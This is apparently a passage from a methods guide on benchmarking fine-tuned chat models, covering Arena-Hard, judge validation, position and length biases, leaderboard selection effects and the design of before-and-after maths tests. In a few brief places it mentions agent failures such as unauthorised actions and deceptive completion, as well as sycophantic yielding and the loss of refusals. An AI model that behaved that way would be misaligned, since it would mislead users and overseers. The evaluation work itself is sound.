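Asking for more detail raised the uncorrected score by nine points and lowered the corrected one by about two, so style control countered this simple way of inflating a score. But after correction, the heavily formatted version scored seven points below the unmodified model. Either the extra formatting made the content worse, or the correction took away too much, in which case a method that changes a model's formatting could look worse than it is.

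### What Arena-Hard v2.0 changed

The 2025 version replaced the prompts, the baselines and the judge. By Yorke's count, the 500 hard prompts are 253 coding and 247 mathematics problems, and their baseline is o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. A separate set of 250 creative writing prompts uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as its baseline. The official setup uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies style control. GPT-4.1 is the alternative judge, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) prefers it because it is easier to keep to one version of it, which makes results more reproducible.

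The two parts need separate scores. Gemma 3 27B scores 68.8% on creative writing and 12.0% on the hard prompts in the same paper. An average of the two would mostly reflect the choice of baselines and the number of prompts in each part.

Small models may score too low on the hard prompts for a useful comparison. Even against v0.1's weaker baseline, Meng and colleagues' SFT models in the Base setup had win rates of only 1.3% (Mistral 7B) and 3.3% (Llama 3 8B).

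Papers also depart from the official setup or misdescribe it. *SPARD* (2026) reports the creative writing part with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline, so its scores can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard. It also cites a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, but Li and colleagues measured that on v0.1, with different prompts, a different judge and a different baseline. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the 750 prompts as evenly split between technical and creative tasks, but the split is two to one. An "Arena-Hard" score is hard to interpret unless the paper states the version, part, judge and baseline, and whether style control was on.

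### What these tests barely measure

HH, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score one reply to one message, and MT-Bench conversations end after two turns. None of these benchmarks would reveal a model that forgets an instruction after ten turns or gradually gives in to a user who keeps insisting on something false.

**Factual accuracy.** The judge usually has only its own knowledge to rely on, so it can miss an invented citation. It may also fail to use the knowledge it has. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, with two answer orders each, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when it solved the problem first, as Arena-Hard requires, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written separately. Newer judges are much better at mathematics, but the same problem arises with any fact the judge hasn't learned.

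**Safety.** Zheng and colleagues admit that their work "largely neglects safety", and Arena-Hard's criteria don't include it. The prompts are mostly ordinary requests, so a model that no longer refuses dangerous ones could keep its score. These tests alone can't show that a method makes models safer.

The standard chat benchmarks use one answer per prompt, so a model's score doesn't drop if a method makes it repeat the same few ideas. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses NoveltyBench alongside these benchmarks. NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that call for a range of answers.

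### Real prompts, written rubrics and checkable instructions

WildBench (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations with chatbots. Each task comes with a checklist of questions that a good answer should satisfy, which the judge goes through before giving a verdict. One score is based on each answer alone. The other is based on comparisons with answers from three baseline models of different strength, which helps when a single baseline would be too strong or too weak. To limit length bias, a narrow win becomes a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, such as 500. This rule is cruder than a regression but can be checked by hand.

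Prompts from real conversations can make a poor test unless they are carefully selected. Li and colleagues built two sets of 250 prompts from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, one using Arena-Hard's selection method and the other at random. The rank correlation with human rankings was 0.92 for the selected prompts and 0.46 for the random ones. Many everyday requests are so easy that most models handle them equally well. Selecting hard prompts makes a test more informative about which model is stronger, but less representative of what most people ask.

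IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) doesn't need a judge because a program can check whether a model followed the instructions. Its roughly 500 prompts include instructions such as writing more than 400 words, using a keyword at least three times or leaving out commas. One score is the share of instructions a model follows, and the other is the share of prompts on which it follows every instruction. On a prompt with three instructions, a model that follows two gets two thirds on the first measure and zero on the second. Each score also has a lenient version, which forgives small differences such as an introductory line before the answer.

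In MT-Bench's Hawaii question, the model has to start every sentence with A. A program could check this, but MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to judge it together with the quality of the writing and give a single grade. IFEval adds a separate measure of whether a model followed the instruction. It doesn't measure the quality of the writing, so a dull or false answer can get full marks, and it is better used alongside a win rate than in place of one.

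Creative Writing v3 tests writing quality with 32 prompts on difficult material such as humour, romance and unusual points of view. A Claude model grades each piece against a rubric and also compares pieces in pairs to produce an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. With so few prompts, one or two unusual pieces can affect the result.

A newer kind of test measures how models behave when they act for a user. On 8 October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced an Alignment Index based on real agent sessions, with failure signals that include unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. These failures rarely arise when a model only has to write one answer. But because the index needs sessions with real users, it is of little help to a researcher who has to compare twenty checkpoints in a week.

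### Which suites 2026 papers still report

Recent papers on DPO-type losses still mostly use the older suites, as *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* does. Qu et al. and Gorbatovski et al. use the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval 2, and *SP^2DPO* uses Arena-Hard. *SPARD* and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which train chat models with reinforcement learning, use the newer Arena-Hard v2.0, and *SPARD* also uses Creative Writing v3. These are only a handful of papers, so the pattern may not hold across the field.

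Researchers still use the older suites partly because they need published scores to compare new methods with, and AlpacaEval 2 scores for the UltraFeedback recipe have been available since 2024. The suites also suit models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which can win a measurable share of comparisons against a 2023 baseline. They are out of date for stronger models. By September 2024, Meng and colleagues had trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had 55.0%, though few people would conclude that it was the worse assistant overall.

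AlpacaEval 2, with both raw and length-controlled win rates, is still a sensible choice for comparing 8B models. It is best used together with Arena-Hard v0.1, which has harder prompts, and IFEval, which doesn't need a judge. MT-Bench adds little. Arena-Hard v2.0 is the better starting point for stronger models, with its two parts reported separately.

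## Checking a model judge against people

The win rates a judge produces are useful only if people would have produced similar ones. Researchers check this at two levels. Item-level agreement is the share of single comparisons on which the judge and a person pick the same response. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of the models, based on average results, matches people's ranking.

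A judge can get many individual comparisons wrong and still rank the models correctly. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and the judge gets a random quarter of the comparisons wrong. Its win rate for A is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 55%, so A still wins, but by half the margin. If the errors favour one model, the order can flip even when agreement is high, as happened when a change of prompt reversed GPT-4's choice between DPO and PPO summaries.

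Raw agreement also includes lucky matches. Cohen's κ corrects for them:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters chose independently, each giving each verdict at their usual rate. When two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. If people prefer the first answer 90% of the time, a judge that always picks the first answer also reaches 90% agreement, but its κ is zero.

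### The MT-Bench human study and later results

The usual evidence for model judges comes from a 2023 study in which Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on first-turn answers 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

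The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. Agreement was nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% for the closest. Two DPO variants trained from the same SFT model are a close pair, so 70% is the better estimate of how often a judge will agree with people about them.

Newer judges score about the same on this test. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on 2,391 of the human-labelled comparisons and found agreement of 79% to 85%, with κ between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, but their percentages leave out human ties and κ appears to count them, which probably explains part of the gap. If the three verdicts were equally common, a κ of 0.51 would correspond to 67% agreement, almost exactly GPT-4's result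 from 2023.

The judges differed much more on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items whose labels reflect objective correctness, with κ ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that matches people's tastes in chat may still be a poor choice for prompts about mathematics or code.

### Chatbot Arena, the human standard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, supplies the human ranking that automatic chat suites try to match. Visitors compare two models and vote before learning which models they are. By May 2025, two years after its launch, the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025). AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate has a 0.98 correlation with this ranking, and Arena-Hard v0.1 has a 98.6% correlation.

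Those correlations cover models of very different strength, so a suite can rank dozens of chatbots almost perfectly and still fail to predict which of two fine-tuned versions of an 8B model people would prefer.

Length and formatting influence human voters too, so Arena also offers a ranking with style control, the same correction that Arena-Hard uses. A suite may match this ranking better than the uncorrected one, so a paper that reports a correlation with Arena should specify which ranking it used.

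*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the ranking itself. Its researchers examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, cast between January 2024 and April 2025. They found an undisclosed policy that let a few providers test many variants in private, as many as 27 in one case, and publish only the best one. They also found, according to The Decoder, that Arena had deactivated 205 of the 243 models without explanation.

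Private testing can inflate a model's Arena rating. Arena ratings can have 95% intervals of about ±20 points, which is a standard error of about 10. If a provider privately tests 27 equally good variants and keeps the highest rating, that rating will be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. Votes cast after the release would gradually shrink the error.

Arena's operators rejected the charge of favouritism, replying that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as capacity allows and that larger laboratories submit more. They also disputed an example in which one checkpoint, entered twice, received ratings of 1069 and 1054, because the confidence intervals overlap. Both points may be correct, but they don't address the objection about selection. A rule that is open to everyone still favours whoever enters the most variants, and random differences between the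 ratings of identical checkpoints are the reason the best of 27 ratings is too high.

The rules have since become more explicit. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, Arena (2026) marks the score of an unreleased model as preliminary. The provider must keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score. These rules tie a score to a model that people can use, but they don't correct for a provider choosing the best of several variants.

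### Verdicts that change when the judge runs again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. For the median pair, this rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a minority of difficult pairs caused most of the changes. For each judge, the rate was above 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs.

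The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the 13.6% flip rate. For a pair with exactly that rate and no ties, it is 23.5%. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so the flip rate mixes random variation with position bias. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and both judges were small models from one company. A stronger judge would probably change its verdict less often on answers that differed more in quality.

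Setting the judge's temperature to zero cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The other remedy is a majority vote over repeated runs. At the default temperature, a vote over 3 runs matched the 50-run majority about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. On the least stable pairs, even 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

Rewording the judge's instructions can matter more than repeating calls with the same prompt, because repetition can't show whether the verdict depends on the wording. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

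### Position bias

A judge may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and measured position bias and the position flip rate. Position bias is how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%, and the flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the verdict. Kimi K2.5 had a position bias of only 0.4 percentage points but a flip rate of 9.5%, because its inconsistent verdicts favoured the first and second positions about equally. Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 19.2 points. If a researcher always showed the answers of two equally good models in the same order, this judge would give one of them a win rate of about 69%.

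Most judges became less stable on harder items. Of the 17 that Norman and colleagues tested for this, 13 had a higher flip rate on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The table shows the three with the steepest rise and the only four that improved:

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench (%) | Flip rate, JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 |
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 22.7 |
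| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The researchers turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these judges might do better with it on.

A judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still have position bias. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability across repeated runs of any judge in the study, 0.992, but also the largest position bias.

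The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) averaged the results from both orders for 50 open-weight judges. Mean agreement with human labels over eight benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 62.5%.

However, averaging made the judges worse on one of the eight, the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer in each pair is the worse one. Agreement fell from 48.3% to 45.6%, further below the 50% expected by chance. Mukherjee and Sitaram explain that position bias had masked part of a length bias. A rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs.

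### Length

In *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, the paper that introduced AdapAlpaca, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether people share a model judge's preference for longer answers. They compared GPT-4's normal answers to the AlpacaEval prompts with those it gave when told to be detailed, relevant and logical. With GPT-4 as the judge, these instructions raised the win rate from 50.00% to 70.16%.

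Human raters liked the fuller answers nearly as much, preferring them 66.7% of the time. The study also tried instructions to be concise or detailed, and compared all three versions with baseline answers of similar length:

| Win rate (%) | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, relevant and logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, normal baseline | 10.8 | 61.6 | 66.7 |
| Judge, normal baseline | 16.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
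| Judge, length-controlled | 35.2 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| People, baseline of similar length | 29.6 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Judge, baseline of similar length | 28.4 | 57.8 | 55.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is far from human preference, since it differs from the first row by 7 to 24 points. That comparison is too harsh, because the correction estimates the win rate at equal length. The fourth row is a fairer target, and the length-controlled win rate differs from it by about 5 to 7 points. When the judge compared answers of similar length, its win rates were within about a point of people's on all three versions.

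They also checked how much of DPO's benefit comes from length, using the Tülu 2 models at three sizes. DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 6.5 at 13 billion and 8.3 at 70 billion. It also made the answers about 40% longer, but most of the improvement remained against baselines of similar length, with gains of 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points.

Some model judges prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds no useful detail. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Answers with no useful content have also scored highly on these suites.

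Recent judges may be less sensitive to length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. They tested this with one judging prompt and one benchmark, and they warn against assuming that the problem is solved. The LLMBar results suggest that sensitivity to length persists in many open-weight judges.

### Self-preference

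Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than people do. Researchers measure it by comparing a model's win rate under its own judgment with its win rate under human judgment. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and the first Claude model gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether the effect was real. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

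A judge that favours its own answers may also favour answers from models trained on its preferences. If GPT-4 chose the winners in the training pairs, the trained model may learn GPT-4's preferences, and a GPT-4 judge would then score it higher. A method that fits its training pairs more closely would gain more from this, even if people saw no improvement. The remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the model that labelled the pairs. A judge's bias towards baseline answers it wrote itself matters less because it lowers every method's score, although the amount may vary with each method's style.

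### Picking the best of several answers to one prompt

Best-of-N sampling and building preference pairs from a model's own responses both depend on comparing answers to the same prompt. A judge can be bad at this and still look accurate overall. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The grades correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

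The overall figure is higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that can tell these prompts apart can reach a respectable correlation without identifying the best of the four answers. The answer GPT-5 graded highest was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Choosing by its grades gave 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have given. The reference scores, which came with the dataset, are only a proxy for quality, so errors in them may explain part of the shortfall.

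Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave identical grades to about two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. That test included some very easy pairs. In a stricter test with four answers, direct comparison did worse than grading. Anyone who uses a judge to select answers therefore has to test it on the same selection task.

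The choice of judge also mattered. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible improvement, Claude Sonnet 4 captured 48% and Llama 3.3 70B captured 19%. Easy items can hide such weaknesses. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating the other four answers.

### Two judges that agreed on the winner

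Two model judges can give a method nearly the same overall score and still disagree on many individual comparisons. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of steering a model to emphasise one value, such as social justice, without emphasising others. DeepSeek and GPT-4o judged the same 7,200 comparisons and gave the leading method scores of 15.25 and 15.42 points, but they agreed on 59.2% of the individual comparisons (κ = 0.393).

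Pan and colleagues conclude that the noise in single verdicts averages out. This is true of the winner, which led by more than seven points under both judges, but less so of the other methods. One came eighth under DeepSeek, with 1.50 points, and second under GPT-4o, with 8.08. The rank correlation over all nine methods is only about 0.5, so a second judge can confirm a clear winner without settling the order of the others.

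People also labelled 240 of the comparisons. DeepSeek's verdict matched the human majority 70% of the time, while the three people who labelled every item agreed with one another 64% of the time. These figures exclude one annotator whose labels were unrelated to those of the other annotators and the judge. Screening annotators partly by their agreement with the judge makes the judge look better, so it is safer to screen them only against one another.

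### A procedure for validating a judge

1. **Swap the order.** Judge every pair both ways, score a split as half a win for each model, and report the share of splits. For comparison, the median judge in Norman and colleagues' study had a flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.
2. **Repeat.** Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with response caching off so that each run is new. Use extra runs on the pairs whose verdict changes, and try a second wording of the prompt on a subset.
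3. **Use a second judge family.** Choose one that did not label the training pairs, and report both sets of win rates. If the judges put two methods in different orders, don't rank those two.
4. **Check a human-labelled sample.** As in the summarisation test, draw it from the comparisons that decide the result and report the human win rate next to the judge's. Have at least two people label each item without seeing the judge's verdict or the models' names, and report κ and the agreement between people as well. If the judge and the human majority disagree on 30% of 200 pairs, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about four points, so a sample of this size can reveal only a large bias towards one method.

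## Running a mathematics test before and after fine-tuning

Mathematics problems suit a before-and-after test because a script, rather than a judge, checks the answers, so a longer or more polished response doesn't score higher. Problems with several steps also help detect a small loss of ability, because one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. For example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake solves 85% of eight-step problems. If its accuracy per step falls to 95%, it solves only 66%.

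### The procedure

1. Choose a test on which the starting model gets a middling score.
2. Search the training data for the test problems and for others like them.
3. Fix the prompt, the output limit, the sampling settings and the rule for finding the answer.
4. Run the starting model and save every response.
5. Run the trained model with identical settings.
6. Count the problems that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right.
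7. Read a sample of the newly wrong responses.

Step 4 matters because published scores for the same model can differ. With five worked examples in the prompt, Meng and colleagues measured 68.7% on GSM8K for Llama 3 8B Instruct, while Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, measured 74.8%. A researcher who took the "before" score from one paper and ran only the "after" test could be off by six points before any training. Meng and colleagues also found that the score fell by 18 points after SimPO, while Yuan and colleagues found a fall of 3.5 points. Yuan and colleagues reused some of Meng and colleagues' trained models without saying which, so this difference could come from the training or the test.

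### The datasets and their headroom

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems at primary-school level, plus about 7,500 for training. In a typical problem, a baker fills six trays with 12 rolls each and sells three quarters of them at 50 cents apiece, and the model has to work out her takings ($27). The difficulty lies in doing several easy calculations in the right order.

MATH contains competition problems in algebra, geometry, probability, number theory and other subjects. One problem might be to find the probability that two dice add up to a prime number. The answer is 15/36, or 5/12, and the scoring script has to accept both. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 problems that takes a tenth as long to run as the full test set.

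The AIME sets come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each year's two papers have 30 problems in total, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In a typical problem, contestants count the ways to colour a figure under some restriction and give the remainder when that number is divided by 1,000.

The choice between them depends on headroom. A model that scores 1% has almost nothing to lose. Near 100%, most of the problems are so easy for the model that it can get noticeably worse and still solve them. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many small models under one protocol, and four of them show how the best choice shifts:

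| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 57.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 77.1 | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 94.1 | 52.3 | 39.0 |

AIME is useless for detecting damage in the first model, which solves fewer than one problem in 30. For the last model, which was trained on a much stronger model's written reasoning, AIME has more headroom than MATH-500. GSM8K suits the UltraFeedback recipe's SFT models, which scored 28% (Mistral 7B) and 46% (Llama 3 8B) in Meng and colleagues' tests, but it is too easy for Qwen3 8B, which scores about 93%.

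The leading AI systems now solve olympiad problems, so these sets can no longer rank them. The sets still detect damage from fine-tuning in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the sizes researchers use to compare preference methods.

### Worked examples and chat templates

Many protocols put a few solved problems in the prompt before the test problem. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* uses eight for GSM8K and four for MATH-500. These examples show the model how to reason and what form its answer should take. Chat models can do without them, but tests dropped them gradually. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* says that the tests for Tülu 3, a family of open models trained in 2024, still mixed prompts with and without examples.

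Even the order of the examples can affect the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) put the same five examples in five different orders, and Qwen3 8B's scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Five orders on one model are too few to show how large the effect usually is, but the range is reason enough to keep the order fixed.

A chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried three formats: the template with an instruction written for mathematics, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with the template and instruction, and worst with the bare question. Pretrained models without chat training sometimes do better with the bare question, so no single format is fair for comparing a pretrained model with its chat version. The models compared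 before and after preference training are normally both chat models, so they can share a template. Meng and colleagues nevertheless list a template mismatch as one possible reason for the drop in mathematics scores they measured.

### The output limit

The test software stops every response at a maximum number of tokens. Verma ran Qwen3 8B on all of GSM8K with different limits and changed nothing else:

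| Limit (tokens) | Responses cut off (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 59.2 | 51.6 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.2 |

If preference training makes responses longer, a token limit that was high enough for the starting model may cut off the trained model's responses, and the score will fall even though the reasoning is intact. A generous limit adds little computation. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew from 290 to 293 tokens and accuracy stayed the same.

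Models that write out long reasoning before they answer need a much higher token limit. With thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3 8B used all of them on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for most of their models. The share of responses that hit the limit should appear next to both scores, because if it differs between the two models, the limit may have affected the comparison.

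Stop strings, the pieces of text at which the software ends a response, can cause the same problem. One widely used test suite included the colon as a stop string for a time, so a chat model that began with "Here is the solution:" would stop there and get no credit.

### Finding the answer in the response

A strict extraction rule accepts a number only after a set marker, such as the four hash signs that precede the answer in GSM8K's own solutions. A flexible rule takes the last number in the response. Verma applied both to one saved set of responses and got 87.9% with the strict rule and 90.4% with the flexible one. A third rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.6% because it often picked up intermediate results.

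The gap is wider for models that ignore the requested format. In *zip2zip++* (2026), Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% on GSM8K with strict extraction and 75% with flexible extraction. On MATH-500, it scored 12% and 36%. Flexible extraction can also mark correct answers wrong. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report that Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% on GSM8K when a script took the last number and 95.5% when people found the answers. The script took the wrong number when a model added other figures after the answer, and it rejected "24.0" where the key had 24.

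Extraction errors can distort a before-and-after test because they often affect one model more than the other. *vSkipper* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a version modified to skip some of its layers. The modified model scored 5.5 points worse under the flexible rule but 5.3 points better under the strict rule. The modified model sometimes wrote "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the flexible rule extracted 95. The original model often left out the marker or put a dollar sign after it, and the strict rule rejected a fifth of its responses.

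*vSkipper*'s remedy is to use the strict answer wherever the script can read one and the flexible answer otherwise, for both models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a longer version that tries several markers in turn, then falls back on a number near the end of the text. Because Gemma 3 models did badly on the strict score, it also gives a loose score that only requires the extracted text to contain the right answer. This can mark a wrong answer as correct, such as 15 when the right answer is 5. For MATH, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal.

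### A worked example

Meng and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 68.7% on GSM8K before preference training with SimPO and 50.7% afterwards. On the test's 1,319 problems, those scores correspond to 906 and 669 correct answers, an apparent loss of 237 problems, or 18.0 points.

Suppose that 150 of the lost answers (an invented number) were correct but the scoring script could not read them. The trained model would then have solved 819 problems, for a true score of 62.1%. The true loss would be 87 problems, or 6.6 points, and formatting would account for nearly two thirds of the apparent loss.

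*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that an error of that size is possible. Strict extraction found no answer in 227 to 266 of the 1,319 responses from each of three versions of a model. One version beat another under the strict rule, but under the flexible rule they were only two correct answers apart.

Reading a random sample of the lost answers gives an estimate of how many were actually right. If 32 of 50 turn out to be right, then about 64% of the 237, or 152, probably were. This assumes that no problem went from wrong to right. If some did, more than 237 responses newly failed, and the sample should come from all of them. The starting model's failures need to be read in the same way, because some of its correct answers may be unreadable too.

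A formatting failure is a loss of instruction following, and a clearer prompt may fix it. It can still matter to a developer whose software has to read the model's output.

### One response or several

GSM8K evaluations commonly use one response per problem at temperature zero. On AIME, a single run is nearly useless, because each problem is worth 3.3 points and the score can vary a lot with the random seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a set this small, and they used three for MATH-500. They also found that changing the temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points.

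Average accuracy over runs is the figure to report for a before-and-after test. Some papers instead report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This can hide a loss. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 50% to 30%, its average accuracy on that problem falls by 20 points, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts falls only from 99.9% to 97.2%. Pass@k can also hide a gain. DeepScaleR, a model trained with reinforcement learning, beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt and by 0.2 points with ten.

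Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many responses, has a similar weakness. The result doesn't change as long as the right answer stays more common than any single wrong one. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) uses voting to compare ways of improving a model's answers with more computation per problem. Voting is reasonable for that purpose, but it can hide the damage that a test before and after fine-tuning is meant to detect.

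### Wrong labels and familiar problems

Some of GSM8K's problems are ambiguous, and some of its official answers are wrong. GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version released in 2025, drops 110 of the 1,319 test problems and changes the answers to 10 others. These flaws make little difference to a before-and-after comparison when a model scores between 30% and 70%, but when it scores above 95%, many of its remaining "errors" may be caused by flaws in the dataset.

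Contamination is a separate problem, because test problems circulate online and a model may have seen them in pretraining and remember the answers. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Many models did worse on the new problems, including ones from the Phi and Mistral families, but the strongest models of the time did not. When people picked out the final answers from its responses, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on the new set and 95.5% on the old one.

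GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024, turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. Models tended to score lower when the numbers changed. Unlike a fixed test set, the templates can generate new problems after a model is trained, although the structure of each problem stays the same.

Both models in a before-and-after test start from the same memorised material, so contamination distorts the difference between their scores less than it distorts either score. It still makes the difference harder to interpret, because preference training might make a model forget memorised answers without harming its reasoning, or harm its reasoning while leaving it able to recite answers it could no longer work out.

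The best-known case involves MATH-500 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a paper from July 2025, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. The model reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so less than 5% of the time. The Qwen model could not do this for problems published after its release. Another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by about 21 points.

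*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes that rise to contamination, while *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to a habit of reasoning in code that the model had already learned and that training brought out. On either explanation, a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen 2.5 model is weak evidence that training taught it any mathematics. Li and Gorbatovski and colleagues both used this model family for their mathematics comparisons, so their rankings need testing on other model families.

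### When the training data contains similar problems

A mathematics test measures how well fine-tuning preserves a model's existing ability only if the training was about something else. Training on general chat data such as UltraFeedback roughly meets this condition. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* trains its models on GSM8K's training problems and then tests them on GSM8K and MATH-500. Its scores are a valid measure of how well each method teaches mathematics, but they can't show whether a method preserves abilities that it doesn't train.

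Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes the same problem worse, because the reward comes from the same kind of script that scores the test. The model learns both to solve such problems and to put the answer where the script looks for it. The gain can outweigh damage elsewhere, so the total score rises and the researcher sees no loss.

Gains of this kind may also be narrow. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested Oat-Zero and LIMR, two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 20.7% on AIME 2024 and 8.7% on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero scored 28.0% and 8.8%, and LIMR scored 30.7% and 7.8%. Both improved on the older contest but changed little on the newer one, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting. With only 30 problems a year, the evidence from either model alone is weak, but they saw the same pattern in several others.

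If fine-tuning included mathematics, testing the model on new mathematics problems can show whether its gains are real. Checking whether it kept its earlier abilities requires tests in subjects that the training left out.

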